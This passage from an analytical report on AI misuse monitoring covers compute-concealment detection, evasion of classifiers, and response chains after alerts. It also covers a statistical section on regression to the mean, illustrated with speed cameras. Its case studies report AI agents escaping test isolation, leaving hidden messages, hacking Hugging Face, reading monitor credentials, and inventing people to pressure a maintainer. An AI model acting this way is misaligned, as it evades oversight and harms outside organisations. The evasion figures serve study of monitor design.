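| Gargiulo and Kulp | Laboratory, one GPU | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 28–69% of training speed |
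| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs within a day | 93% more compute |
| Kimpson | Laboratory, one GPU | At least 99.9% | Not measured |

Most attempts at concealment did much worse than these. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of methods, testing the classifier on each family after training it on the others. On average it recognised 92% of the disguised training, and at least 99.6% when the training was spread over several GPUs. The 43% rate was for one of two families designed by an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, and the rate for the other was 87%. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a method, it caught that method every time, so the main danger is a method that the monitor's developers haven't thought of.

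For the same reason, I would not rely much on the 98% that Gargiulo and Kulp achieved with an extra rule, which they wrote to catch a method that had already got past their classifier. The result shows that developers can repair a known weakness, but not that the repaired monitor would catch a new method. I would also be cautious about Kimpson's high detection rate, because the concealment methods were not adapted to the detector and did not include the one that had worked best in the two earlier laboratory studies.

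Concealment makes training slower or less efficient. A loss of 28% to 69% of training speed means that the same training takes about 39% to 226% more GPU time. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much extra compute a language model of 30 million weights needed, under two forms of concealment, to perform as well as one trained openly. The first form needed 93% more compute and hid 73% of windows. The second needed 267% more and hid only 55%, so an operator would have no reason to choose it. Better-tuned training settings reduced the first form's extra compute to 81%.

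Nobody knows yet whether the overhead of concealment would be similar for the largest models. If it is, concealment would nearly double the compute required, which would be a serious obstacle for a developer whose training run already uses most of its hardware. It would be a much smaller obstacle for someone making small changes to an existing model.

None of the four studies tested a monitor on the ordinary work of a commercial data centre. The three laboratory studies used real hardware, but the researchers chose the workloads. In the fourth study, a simulation, the researchers also chose how the hardware behaved.

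### Ten hidden jobs among 10,000

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 ordinary jobs and 10 hidden training jobs, and its monitor examines each job once with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report. The false-positive rate of 3.06% gives about 306 false alarms, and the detection rate of 98.9% gives about 10 true ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 10 / 316, or about 3%. It was 97% in the researchers' test because more than half of their data came from training.

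If concealment cut the detection rate for the hidden jobs to 43%, the monitor would catch about four of them, and its precision would be just over 1%.

The published rates appear to be for 30-second windows, not whole jobs, so the calculation holds only if the monitor examines one window of each job. An hour-long job contains 120 separate windows. If errors were independent and a single flagged window triggered an alarm, an ordinary hour-long job would have about a 98% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.9694^120).

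The company could instead raise an alarm only if the monitor flags at least half of a job's windows. The monitor would flag an average of about four of an ordinary job's 120 windows, so if its errors are independent, the count would almost never reach 60. It would flag about 119 for a hidden training job. Under these assumptions, an hour of observation would catch all ten hidden jobs with no false alarms.

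Errors on the same job will often persist, since a program that looks like training now will probably still look like training in an hour. In the extreme case, 3.06% of ordinary jobs look like training in every window, and the company gets 306 false alarms however long it watches. If only 0.5% do, and repeated observation removes all other errors, there are 50 false alarms and precision is 10 / 60, or about 17%. The company can't determine which case applies from published window-level rates, so it would have to measure false alarms per job on its own customers' ordinary work.

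Kimpson and colleagues simulated both the benefits and the limits of watching for longer. At a 1% false-positive rate per five-minute window, a building with no hidden training would produce about three flagged windows a day. So they used a test that accumulates evidence. For each window, the test estimates p, the share of windows without hidden training that would score at least as high, and calculates

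1 / (2√p).

The test multiplies these values together as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough (5^5 = 3,125). A window with p = 0.5, which is typical when there is no hidden training, multiplies it by about 0.7. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without hidden training.

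When runs used the most effective concealment, the test caught 44% of them within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The test would not catch 25 of the 26 remaining runs however long it continued, because they looked so ordinary in most windows that the product did not tend to grow.

Harmless work can cause equally persistent false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that weren't training but had a similar rhythm, such as inference requests that arrive in regular bursts and a GPU's own power-management cycle. Each of the three classifiers they tried flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each load. Longer observation would only add to the evidence against an innocent operator. A verifier could investigate such sources once and then exempt them, but every exemption would leave a gap in the monitor's coverage.

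### Who has to be trusted to supply the readings

All these error rates assume that the readings are genuine. That assumption is fairly safe when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer controls its own software but not the machine it runs on. It is much less safe when a regulator monitors a company that owns its hardware, as some leading AI developers do.

| Source of the readings | Who or what the verifier has to trust |
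|---|---|
| GPU counters, in a cloud company's machines | The cloud company and the chip maker |
| GPU counters, in the monitored company's own machines | Hardware and firmware that the owner can't tamper with |
| Probe on a GPU's power cable | Whoever installs and guards the probe |
| Meter on a building's power supply | Whoever installs and guards the meter |

When the hardware's owner is under suspicion, Rahman and Tajdari's method works only if the owner cannot falsify the counters, substitute other readings on their way to the regulator, or replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the tamper-resistant equipment needed to prevent this does not exist yet.

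Partial measures may help in the meantime. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers cases in which the verifier can trust the host computer but not the GPU, can trust neither, or can trust both only in part. It proposes giving the GPU small puzzles and timing the answers, since other work on the same chip slows them down. This can give a rough indication that the GPU is busy even if its own reports are unreliable. NVIDIA already sells a secure channel between the computer and GPU that protects basic readings, but it doesn't guarantee a correct account of everything the GPU has done.

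External meters don't depend on the owner's software, but somebody has to protect them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. A meter also measures only what passes through it. Kimpson's probe, for example, missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot in the computer. Combining sources can help. Rahman and Tajdari found that some of their concealment methods caused extra activity that a meter at the wall socket picked up but the GPU's counters did not.

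Even a perfect meter says little about how much computing took place, which matters for rules that apply only above a certain amount. The power a GPU draws is

energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

A GPU that uses 300 watts for calculation could be doing 300 trillion operations a second at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 600 trillion at half a picojoule. The energy per operation depends on details that a power meter can't measure, such as the precision of the numbers in the calculation.

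*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much hidden work a power reading could not rule out on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The theoretical limit is 116% of what the GPUs could do at full capacity in the number format the operator has declared. It can exceed 100% because the GPUs process some formats faster than others. A schedule that the researchers tested could hide at least 41%. Under the strictest extra conditions they considered, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit falls to 5.9%. But re-running the work would require the operator's program and probably its data, which would remove much of the privacy advantage of using a power meter.

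## Acting on alerts in time

Planted test cases can show that dangerous activity reaches a reviewer who recognises it. Recognising it prevents harm only if someone then intervenes before the damage is done and the intervention works.

### How much harm the whole process prevents

Suppose that 1,000 equally serious incidents would happen in a year without monitoring.

| Step | Share that gets through the step | Incidents left |
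|---|---:|---:|
| The monitor examines the activity | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 760 |
| The operator acts before the damage is done | 50% | 380 |
| The action prevents the harm | 70% | 266 |

The process prevents 266 incidents, or about 27% of the harm (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70), even though each step succeeds at least half the time. Perfect detection would raise that only to 33%, while acting in time on every flagged incident would raise it to 53%.

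The multiplication is valid only if each percentage is conditional, meaning that it describes just the incidents that got through the steps above it. With C for covered, D for detected, T for timely and E for effective, and with the bar read as "given", the share of harm prevented is

P(C) × P(D | C) × P(T | C, D) × P(E | C, D, T).

An operator's overall response time to alerts can be misleading, because most alerts are false and staff may close the obvious false alarms in minutes while the real cases take days.

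Averages can mislead even when they cover only real incidents. Suppose half of the 760 flagged incidents come from amateurs, whom a suspension stops 95% of the time, and half from professionals, whom it stops 45% of the time, so the average is 70%. If staff act in time on 80% of the amateurs' incidents and 20% of the professionals', they act in time on 50% overall, and the process prevents 323 incidents, or 32% of the harm. If those two rates are swapped, both averages stay the same, but the process prevents only 209 incidents, or 21% of the harm, because staff are slower to act on the incidents that a suspension is more likely to stop.

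Acting in time can also be a matter of degree. A thief who copies records at a steady rate for 60 hours has a quarter of them after 15 hours, so cutting off access at that point protects the other three-quarters. When harm builds up like this, the operator can measure the average share of harm still to come when it acts, instead of the share of actions taken in time. It should measure time from the first harmful act, not from the alert, and record the wait for detection, the wait in the queue, the decision and the shutdown separately.

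The calculation covers only incidents that the operator stops directly. Deterrence and repairs to the model could prevent others.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models got out of the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline.

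| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages in an internal software store and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Responders investigated a security alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July |
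| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet, took over an application hosted by another company on 9 July, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | No alert appears in the timeline |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack and told the company |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in, so slow detection can't be the whole explanation. Detection worked on 27 June, when responders traced the alert to agents that were using the software store as a message board and a way to move through the network. But the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

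OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July. It took the store offline the same day and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control of it, but the agents were back on the internet by another route within about a day of the tests resuming. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. One team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had found it in June. If the leaders had known, they might have treated the outage as a problem with the agents' behaviour rather than a software fault to patch.

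The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the more than five and a half hours between, the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitor, which is another reason to act quickly.

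The agents read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Meeting the two 30-minute targets described earlier, which OpenAI set after the incident, would have stopped the tests before then if somebody had rated the alert as severe. They might not have, because the alert at first showed only unusual use of internal accounts.

These agents worked fast enough to do a lot in even an hour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

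Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI's monitoring therefore did not limit the damage at Hugging Face, though it may have limited the damage at OpenAI.

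The coverage gap described earlier made all this more likely, since it left the agents with the fewest restrictions among the least closely watched. OpenAI used monitors that read agents' reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. In these tests, it had also switched off the safeguards that customers' agents have, to measure what the models could do without them.

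Most of what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the signs in May, the decision on 27 June and the response on 19 July.

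### Would an existing monitor have caught it?

OpenAI already offered its customers auto-review, a system in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run and then blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI later tried auto-review on recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

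These results make it plausible that wider coverage would have helped, but both tests have the benefit of hindsight. For its review of past training and tests, OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its reasoning monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the monitor it now uses includes those improvements, it was tested on the same incident that informed them, so the result may overstate how well it would have worked at the time. This is less of a problem for Auto-review, which existed before the incident, but OpenAI still chose to test it on recordings that it knew contained dangerous actions.

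OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for these tests. The rate matters a lot here because the agents were assigned to break into software, so much of their permitted activity would look like an attack. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught this incident, but staff would soon have ignored its alerts.

A page to the security team doesn't stop anything by itself either. Responders received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. A clearer alert might have led to a different decision, but OpenAI's estimate doesn't include how responders act on an alert.

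A fairer test would use the version of the monitor that existed on, say, 1 May. OpenAI could run it on every hacking test from May to July in date order, give the alerts to reviewers who don't know which runs went wrong, and count the alerts per day and the runs that the reviewers would have stopped before 11 July. The improved monitor needs to be tested on an incident that nobody used to improve it.

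Prevention may be easier than detection in this case. OpenAI's models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that customers' agents use. This too was a preliminary experiment on the type of test that had gone wrong.

### A faster response at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public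 software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it.

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First known unsanctioned activity to the alert that led to a shutdown | At least seven weeks | Up to three days |
| Alert to shutdown | Over five and a half hours before staff began stopping tests | Within an hour |
| Source of the alert | General security monitoring | General security monitoring |

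AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on 28 July, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. In both incidents, the agents had acted for days before the alert that ended the tests, so reporting only the response time after an alert would make the incidents look more different than they were.

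AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but its monitoring was only a small part of the reason. The volunteer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. The shutdown may have prevented further attempts, because the agent had considered returning under a new identity. AISI says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

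Detection also depended partly on luck. The agent triggered the alert by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It had turned to Tor because of restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. An agent that did not need Tor might have continued for longer. AISI is now introducing real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, along with tighter limits on internet access.

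### Banning the GTG-1002 hackers

In these two incidents, the operator controlled the computers and could stop the agents. When a customer misuses a model, the company can usually only close the account, and the person behind it remains free to act.

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack around 30 organisations at once, and AI agents carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and, over the next ten days, determined its extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It says a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

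For those victims, Anthropic acted too late to prevent the break-in, but a warning could still help them remove the intruders and change their passwords. For the others, the bans may have prevented a break-in, or the attack may already have failed. The chain calculation would need the state of each attack on the day Anthropic intervened and an estimate of what the group would have done next.

If a company investigates for ten days to find all of the hackers' accounts before banning any, the attacks continue in the meantime. But banning the first account it finds warns the hackers, who may switch to accounts it hasn't found. Banning accounts one by one while warning victims seems a reasonable compromise, though the hackers would presumably notice the first bans.

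Banned hackers also keep whatever they have stolen, and they can return through new accounts or use another company's model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on Mexican government and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. Neither company could have stopped that operation alone by closing accounts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for alerts about malicious agents, and an international exchange through which AI developers and cloud companies would share these alerts and coordinate their responses. This might make bans more effective, but it would also spread information about wrongly suspected customers to more companies.

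### The Tumbler Ridge shooting and referral to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that its monitoring and investigators had identified the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence, and that it had banned the account. OpenAI had considered telling the police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to tell the police.

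OpenAI therefore flagged and banned the account about eight months before the shooting. But the ban could do little to prevent violence that didn't depend on ChatGPT. It also didn't keep the shooter off the service, since OpenAI later found a second account. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, and says it would refer the same account under the new criteria.

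The main argument for referral is that the police can do things a company can't, such as visit the person, talk to the family, apply to remove weapons, and check whether anyone else has reported a concern. When the danger is offline, B in the earlier threshold rule (the harm averted by acting) may be close to zero for a ban. For a referral, it could be several lives, so even a fairly small probability of violence might justify referring someone. Requiring the danger to be imminent also excludes people who are still months away from acting, when there is the most time to help them.

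A wrong referral can also do serious harm. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was writing a story, venting anger or describing an intrusive thought. People who expect a company to report them may stop talking about violent feelings, or move to a service that monitors less. In a country where the police persecute dissidents, a report could be more dangerous than the conversation. Company reviewers usually see only text, often from a user whose name and location they can't confirm.

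The number of false referrals depends on how well reviewers can narrow down the cases. Nobody has published real figures, but suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of their owners would go on to attack someone. If the company reported every account, the police would have 2,000 cases for each real attacker. If its reviewers selected 200 accounts, including those of three of the five attackers, the police would have about 67. If the police then prevented one of the three attacks, the company would have reported 197 people who were not going to attack anyone for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that ratio, but probably not one ten times worse.

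The Tumbler Ridge case can't show whether OpenAI's original threshold was too high, because it is one account that people picked out after a shooting. To judge the threshold, an outsider would need to know how many accounts with similar conversations OpenAI had banned, and how many of their owners later hurt anyone. It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented this attack. Canadian police said they had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they saw the risk, or they might have filed it without acting.

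To avoid the over-reporting that can happen with banks, a company might send emergencies straight to the local police and less clear cases to a specialist unit with mental health staff. The company would keep a record of the cases it decided not to refer, so that an auditor could review a sample. The unit should tell the company which referrals were useful, since otherwise the company can't improve its threshold for referral.

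### Pollution monitors in Gujarat, with and without penalties

None of these incidents has a comparison group, so they can't show how much harm prompt and effective action prevents. Two randomised experiments in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, India, come closer. Both used devices that continuously measure the particles in a factory's smoke, but only the second put a price on the recorded emissions.

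The first experiment, reported in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020), compared 141 plants that had to connect an emissions monitoring device to the state regulator with 139 that would have to do so later. By June 2019, the regulator was receiving data from 97% of the first group still in the comparison and from none of the second.

The regulator responded to the readings in stages. Each week, the five plants with the worst excess emissions got a text message and an email. A plant that stayed among the worst five got a letter after two weeks, a meeting after three, and an inspection after four. The readings had no legal force, so the regulator could penalise a plant only if an inspector took a sample by hand and found it over the limit.

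At the end of the study, the monitored plants' smoke contained about 20 milligrams fewer particles per cubic metre than the other plants' smoke. The overall average was 185 milligrams, and the legal limit was 150. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 76 to an increase of about 37. Compliance with the limit and how dark the smoke looked didn't differ significantly either.

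The experiment didn't rule out an effect from monitoring. Greenstone and colleagues designed the study to detect a cut in emissions of about 20%, but they ended up with fewer measurements than planned, and emissions varied more than twice as much between plants as they had assumed. About 40% of the comparison plants had also installed monitoring devices. These sent no data to the regulator, but having one may have changed how a plant ran its boilers. The regulator introduced inspections only in September 2018, three months before the final survey began.

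Average emissions in the study fell by 45%, from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre, but the unconnected plants improved by a similar amount. If every plant had been connected at once, there would have been no comparison group, and the regulator could have claimed that monitoring nearly halved pollution.

The second experiment began in September 2019, when all 317 plants in the study already had monitors. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, randomly assigned 162 of them to a market in emissions permits. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particles, and plants that expected to exceed their allowance could buy permits from plants that expected a surplus. Plants without enough permits at the end of a period had to pay. The other plants stayed under the old rules, and the regulator did not use their readings to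 choose which ones to inspect.

Two plants emitted more than their permits covered in the first period, and the regulator charged them twice the maximum permit price for each excess kilogram. Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* puts compliance after that at 99%. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, depending on how gaps in the monitors' data are filled.

| Experiment | Comparison plants | Treated plants | Effect on emissions |
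|---|---|---|---|
| First | Old rules, no data sent to the regulator | Old rules, data sent to the regulator, warnings | No significant difference |
| Second | Old rules, with monitors | Permits and automatic charges, with monitors | 20–30% lower |

In the second experiment, plants cut their emissions when the regulator attached consequences to the readings, and monitors without those consequences did not produce the same cut. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the market also let plants trade, limited the total weight of particles instead of their concentration, and set a cap that the regulator tightened over the first few periods. Some of the reduction must come from that stricter cap. The experiment also doesn't show that penalties would work without monitors, because the regulator had to measure each kilogram to charge for it.

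Factories are more comparable to large AI developers than to anonymous chatbot users, because a factory can't reopen tomorrow under another name and has money that a regulator can take. But an AI company could use the same kind of design to measure the value of acting promptly. It could randomly assign alerts about moderate harms, such as spam, to either a team that acts within an hour or the normal queue, and compare how many people received the spam in each group. It should not do this with alerts about serious danger, because they all need the faster response.

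## Separating the effect of monitoring from regression to the mean

An AI company that switches on a monitor for all its users at once has no comparison group like the one in the first Surat experiment, so it will tend to credit the monitor with any fall in harm that follows. A fall is especially likely if the company acted because harm had just been unusually high.

Suppose 1,000 accounts each make an average of two scam attempts a month, and they differ in any given month only by chance. If the attempts are independent, about 53 accounts will make five or more in January, averaging 5.4. The company puts those 53 under close monitoring. Even if monitoring has no effect, they will average about two attempts in February, their usual rate, and the company will record a fall of about 63%.

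Timing can have the same effect. A company is most likely to buy a monitor after a terrible quarter, and the next quarter is usually better even without a monitor. Likewise, a company that drops its monitor after a very quiet year will probably see harm rise.

### Correcting a high count for luck

Real accounts differ, and some with high counts belong to committed criminals. A high count is therefore partly lasting and partly luck, and the empirical Bayes method estimates the share of each.

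Let an account's true rate be the number of incidents it would average per period in the long run. Across comparable accounts, the true rates have a mean of μ and a variance of σ². In any one period, luck moves an account's count x above or below its true rate. If incidents are independent, x follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance due to luck equals the true rate, so it averages μ across the accounts. The total variance of the counts is therefore

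Var(x) = σ² + μ.

Luck in one period doesn't carry over to the next, but the differences in true rates do. The share of the variance that carries over is

w = σ² / (σ² + μ).

An account that was x − μ above the average should then stay above it by only w times as much, which gives

expected rate = μ + w(x − μ) = w·x + (1 − w)·μ.

This is the best straight-line prediction for any distribution of true rates. It is exactly right if the rates follow a gamma distribution, the usual assumption.

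If μ = 4 and σ² = 4, then w is 4 / 8 = 0.5, and an account with 12 incidents has an expected next count of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. If the company starts monitoring the account and the next count is 6, comparing 6 with the earlier 12 gives a 50% reduction, but the fair comparison is with the expected 8, which gives a 25% reduction.

Even a 25% reduction is weak evidence of an effect for a single account. If rates are gamma-distributed, this account would have about a 36% chance of a count of 6 or lower without monitoring. For 100 such accounts, the expected total is 800 with a standard deviation of about 35, so a total of 600 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

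The company can estimate μ and σ² from comparable accounts that it didn't monitor, using their mean count for μ and the variance of their counts minus the mean for σ². For example, counts with a mean of 4 and a variance of 8 give σ² = 4. But misuse often comes in bursts, as when one scam campaign produces 30 messages in an afternoon. Bursts raise the variance, so this estimate of σ² overstates the lasting differences between accounts. That makes w too high and the correction too small.

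A safer method is to take two earlier periods without the monitor and plot each account's incident count in the second period against its count in the first. The slope of the best-fitting line estimates w without assuming that incidents are independent. A longer baseline also reduces regression to the mean, because luck partly averages out. With three periods of data instead of one, w in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

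The hardest part is deciding which accounts are comparable. Suppose reviewers chose the account partly because of its payment history, and accounts with similar histories average 8 incidents, with σ² also 8. Then w is still 0.5, but the expected count is 10, so a later count of 6 is a 40% reduction instead of 25%. British road-safety researchers have long argued about this problem.

### Speed cameras after correction

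Authorities often put speed cameras where many crashes have recently happened, so regression to the mean can make the cameras look more effective than they are. A University of Liverpool press release, *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008), reports a 50% fall in accidents before correcting for this effect and a 19% fall after correcting for it. But the release gives no uncertainty interval or number of cameras, and in an earlier, detailed study by the same research group, the correction for all injury crashes was much smaller.

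That study, *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004), covered 62 fixed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. It compared the three years before each camera with an average of 2.3 years after. To estimate μ for each site, the researchers used a model that predicts crashes from road type, length, traffic and number of junctions. They combined the prediction with the site's own crash record by empirical Bayes, then adjusted for national trends and local changes in traffic.

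The table splits the observed change within 500 metres of the cameras into its parts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Part of the change | All injury crashes | Fatal and serious crashes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observed change | −26% (−36 to −13) | −34% (−51 to −11) |
| Regression to the mean | −5% (−7 to −3) | −18% (−25 to −9) |
| National trend | +4% (−1 to +9) | −5% (−10 to −1) |
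| Less traffic past the camera | −5% (−10 to −1) | −5% (−8 to −2) |
| Slower or otherwise changed driving | −19% (−30 to −8) | −6% (−21 to +12) |
| Total effect of the cameras | −25% (−35 to −14) | −11% (−26 to +9) |

Regression to the mean accounted for little of the fall in all injury crashes but more than half of the fall in fatal and serious ones. The remaining 11% fall in fatal and serious crashes was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that these cameras prevented any deaths or serious injuries. Some of the benefit may also have come from drivers taking other roads, where they could still crash.

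Chance affects counts of serious crashes more because these crashes are rarer. Using Mountain and colleagues' figures for one class of road, w is about 0.89 where the model predicts 15 crashes over the baseline period, but only 0.51 where it predicts two. An AI company that selects accounts by counts of a rare, serious kind of misuse should expect largely the same problem.

The prediction model can also go out of date. It was based on crashes between 1980 and 1991, and roads had since become safer, so the researchers lowered its predictions by 2% a year. For a camera that started in 2001, the reduction was about 24%. Without it, they would have expected too many crashes and overestimated the cameras' effect. Misuse of AI probably changes much faster than road risk, so a company would have to refit its model often.

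*Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (Høye, 2015) evaluated 223 cameras in Norway, again using empirical Bayes and adjusting for trend, traffic and changes in speed limits. Injury crashes fell by a statistically significant 22% on the stretch from 100 metres before the camera to one kilometre after it. The results for people killed or severely injured, and for longer stretches of road, were not significant. Cameras installed from 2004 appeared to reduce both outcomes over up to three kilometres, but results for part of a sample are more likely to be due to chance.

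Studies that correct for regression to the mean can still disagree about how much speed cameras reduce crashes. *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2005) lists earlier studies that corrected for both trend and regression to the mean. Their estimates of the fall in injury crashes range from 19% to 51%, partly because they covered different roads and different distances from the camera. In the paper's own sample, 79 cameras reduced injury crashes by 22%, while speed humps and similar measures reduced them by 44%. A monitor that reduces harm may still reduce it less than making the harmful act physically harder would.

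### The dispute over Britain's national programme

Britain greatly expanded its use of cameras from 2001. The government told Parliament that deaths and serious injuries at camera sites had fallen by 40% (Hansard, 2004), but this figure was not adjusted for regression to the mean. A year later, *The national safety camera programme*, by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, evaluated 38 areas over four years. After allowing for the national trend, it found 22% fewer injury crashes and 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured, but acknowledged that these figures still included regression to the mean.

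An appendix to the evaluation did make the correction, but only for 216 urban sites where the local authorities could supply enough data. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, gives the results:

| Type of site | Outcome | Fall after allowing for trend | Fall after also allowing for regression to the mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed camera | Injury crashes | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Fixed camera | Fatal or serious crashes | 38.9% | 23.5% |
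| Mobile camera | Injury crashes | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| Mobile camera | Fatal or serious crashes | 51.6% | 17.6% |

Allsop thought the correction was probably too large. Two-thirds of the fixed sites were in Staffordshire, where the cameras had done unusually badly, so the sample was not typical. He objected mainly to the comparison group, which was all the classified roads with the same speed limits in six counties. Cameras could only go where there had been speed-related crashes and where engineers had no better remedy. He saw several reasons for such places to have more crashes than ordinary roads in a typical year, and none for them to have fewer. A higher μ would mean less regression to the mean and more credit for the cameras. The researchers who made the correction replied that speeding at the camera sites was fairly typical of roads with those limits.

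Nobody could settle this by calculation because nobody had a list of the sites officials might have chosen. Allsop quotes one analyst's complaint: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!"

He also tried a check that needs no comparison group, using the four areas that had records from the three years before the baseline period. Deaths and serious injuries (or, in some areas, fatal and serious crashes) rose from 757 in those earlier years to 910 in the baseline years, although the national numbers were falling by about 3.5% a year. If these areas had followed the national trend, the baseline figure would have been about 681. So roughly 25% of the 910 was probably a chance increase that would have disappeared without any cameras. For urban sites, this check gave estimates fairly close to the disputed ones.

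Allsop first concluded that speed cameras were preventing about 800 deaths and serious injuries a year in Britain. He later analysed 551 cameras in nine areas and found a 22% fall in fatal or serious crashes near them, about half the effect behind his earlier estimate. According to the RAC Foundation's *Cameras save lives*, the new result implies about 420 a year, and Allsop would give this lower figure more weight. He estimated regression to the mean at about 25% in both analyses, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Using different areas probably explains part of it.

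Dave Finney, a critic of speed cameras, reached a much more negative conclusion about the Thames Valley. *Are the safety benefits of fixed speed cameras real, or imaginary?* (Forster, 2014) reports that Finney found no evidence of fewer collisions, and that a former manager of the cameras called his method badly flawed. Allsop then reanalysed the area using a method as close to Finney's as his data allowed. The RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019) reports that Allsop's estimate of the fall in fatal or serious crashes dropped from 14% to between 6% and 10%, a change that was not statistically significant.

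Both men tried to separate the years officials had used to choose a site from the other years before the camera was installed. Transport Scotland says the ideal baseline would come after the decision to install a camera but before the installation, though this rarely happens on the roads because it takes three years to record enough crashes. An AI company could collect enough data in weeks. It could select accounts by their January counts, use February as the baseline and start the new monitor in March. A clean baseline seems worth a month's delay when the harm is spam. The delay would be indefensible for help with weapons, and the company should use logs from before January as the baseline instead.

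### Ontario switches its cameras off

Ontario provides a test in the opposite direction, because it ended speed camera enforcement. The Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* says that municipalities had installed more than 700 speed cameras since 2019. From 14 November 2025, the province banned municipalities from using these cameras to issue speeding tickets. The ban applied everywhere, so officials did not pick sites with unusually good or bad recent records.

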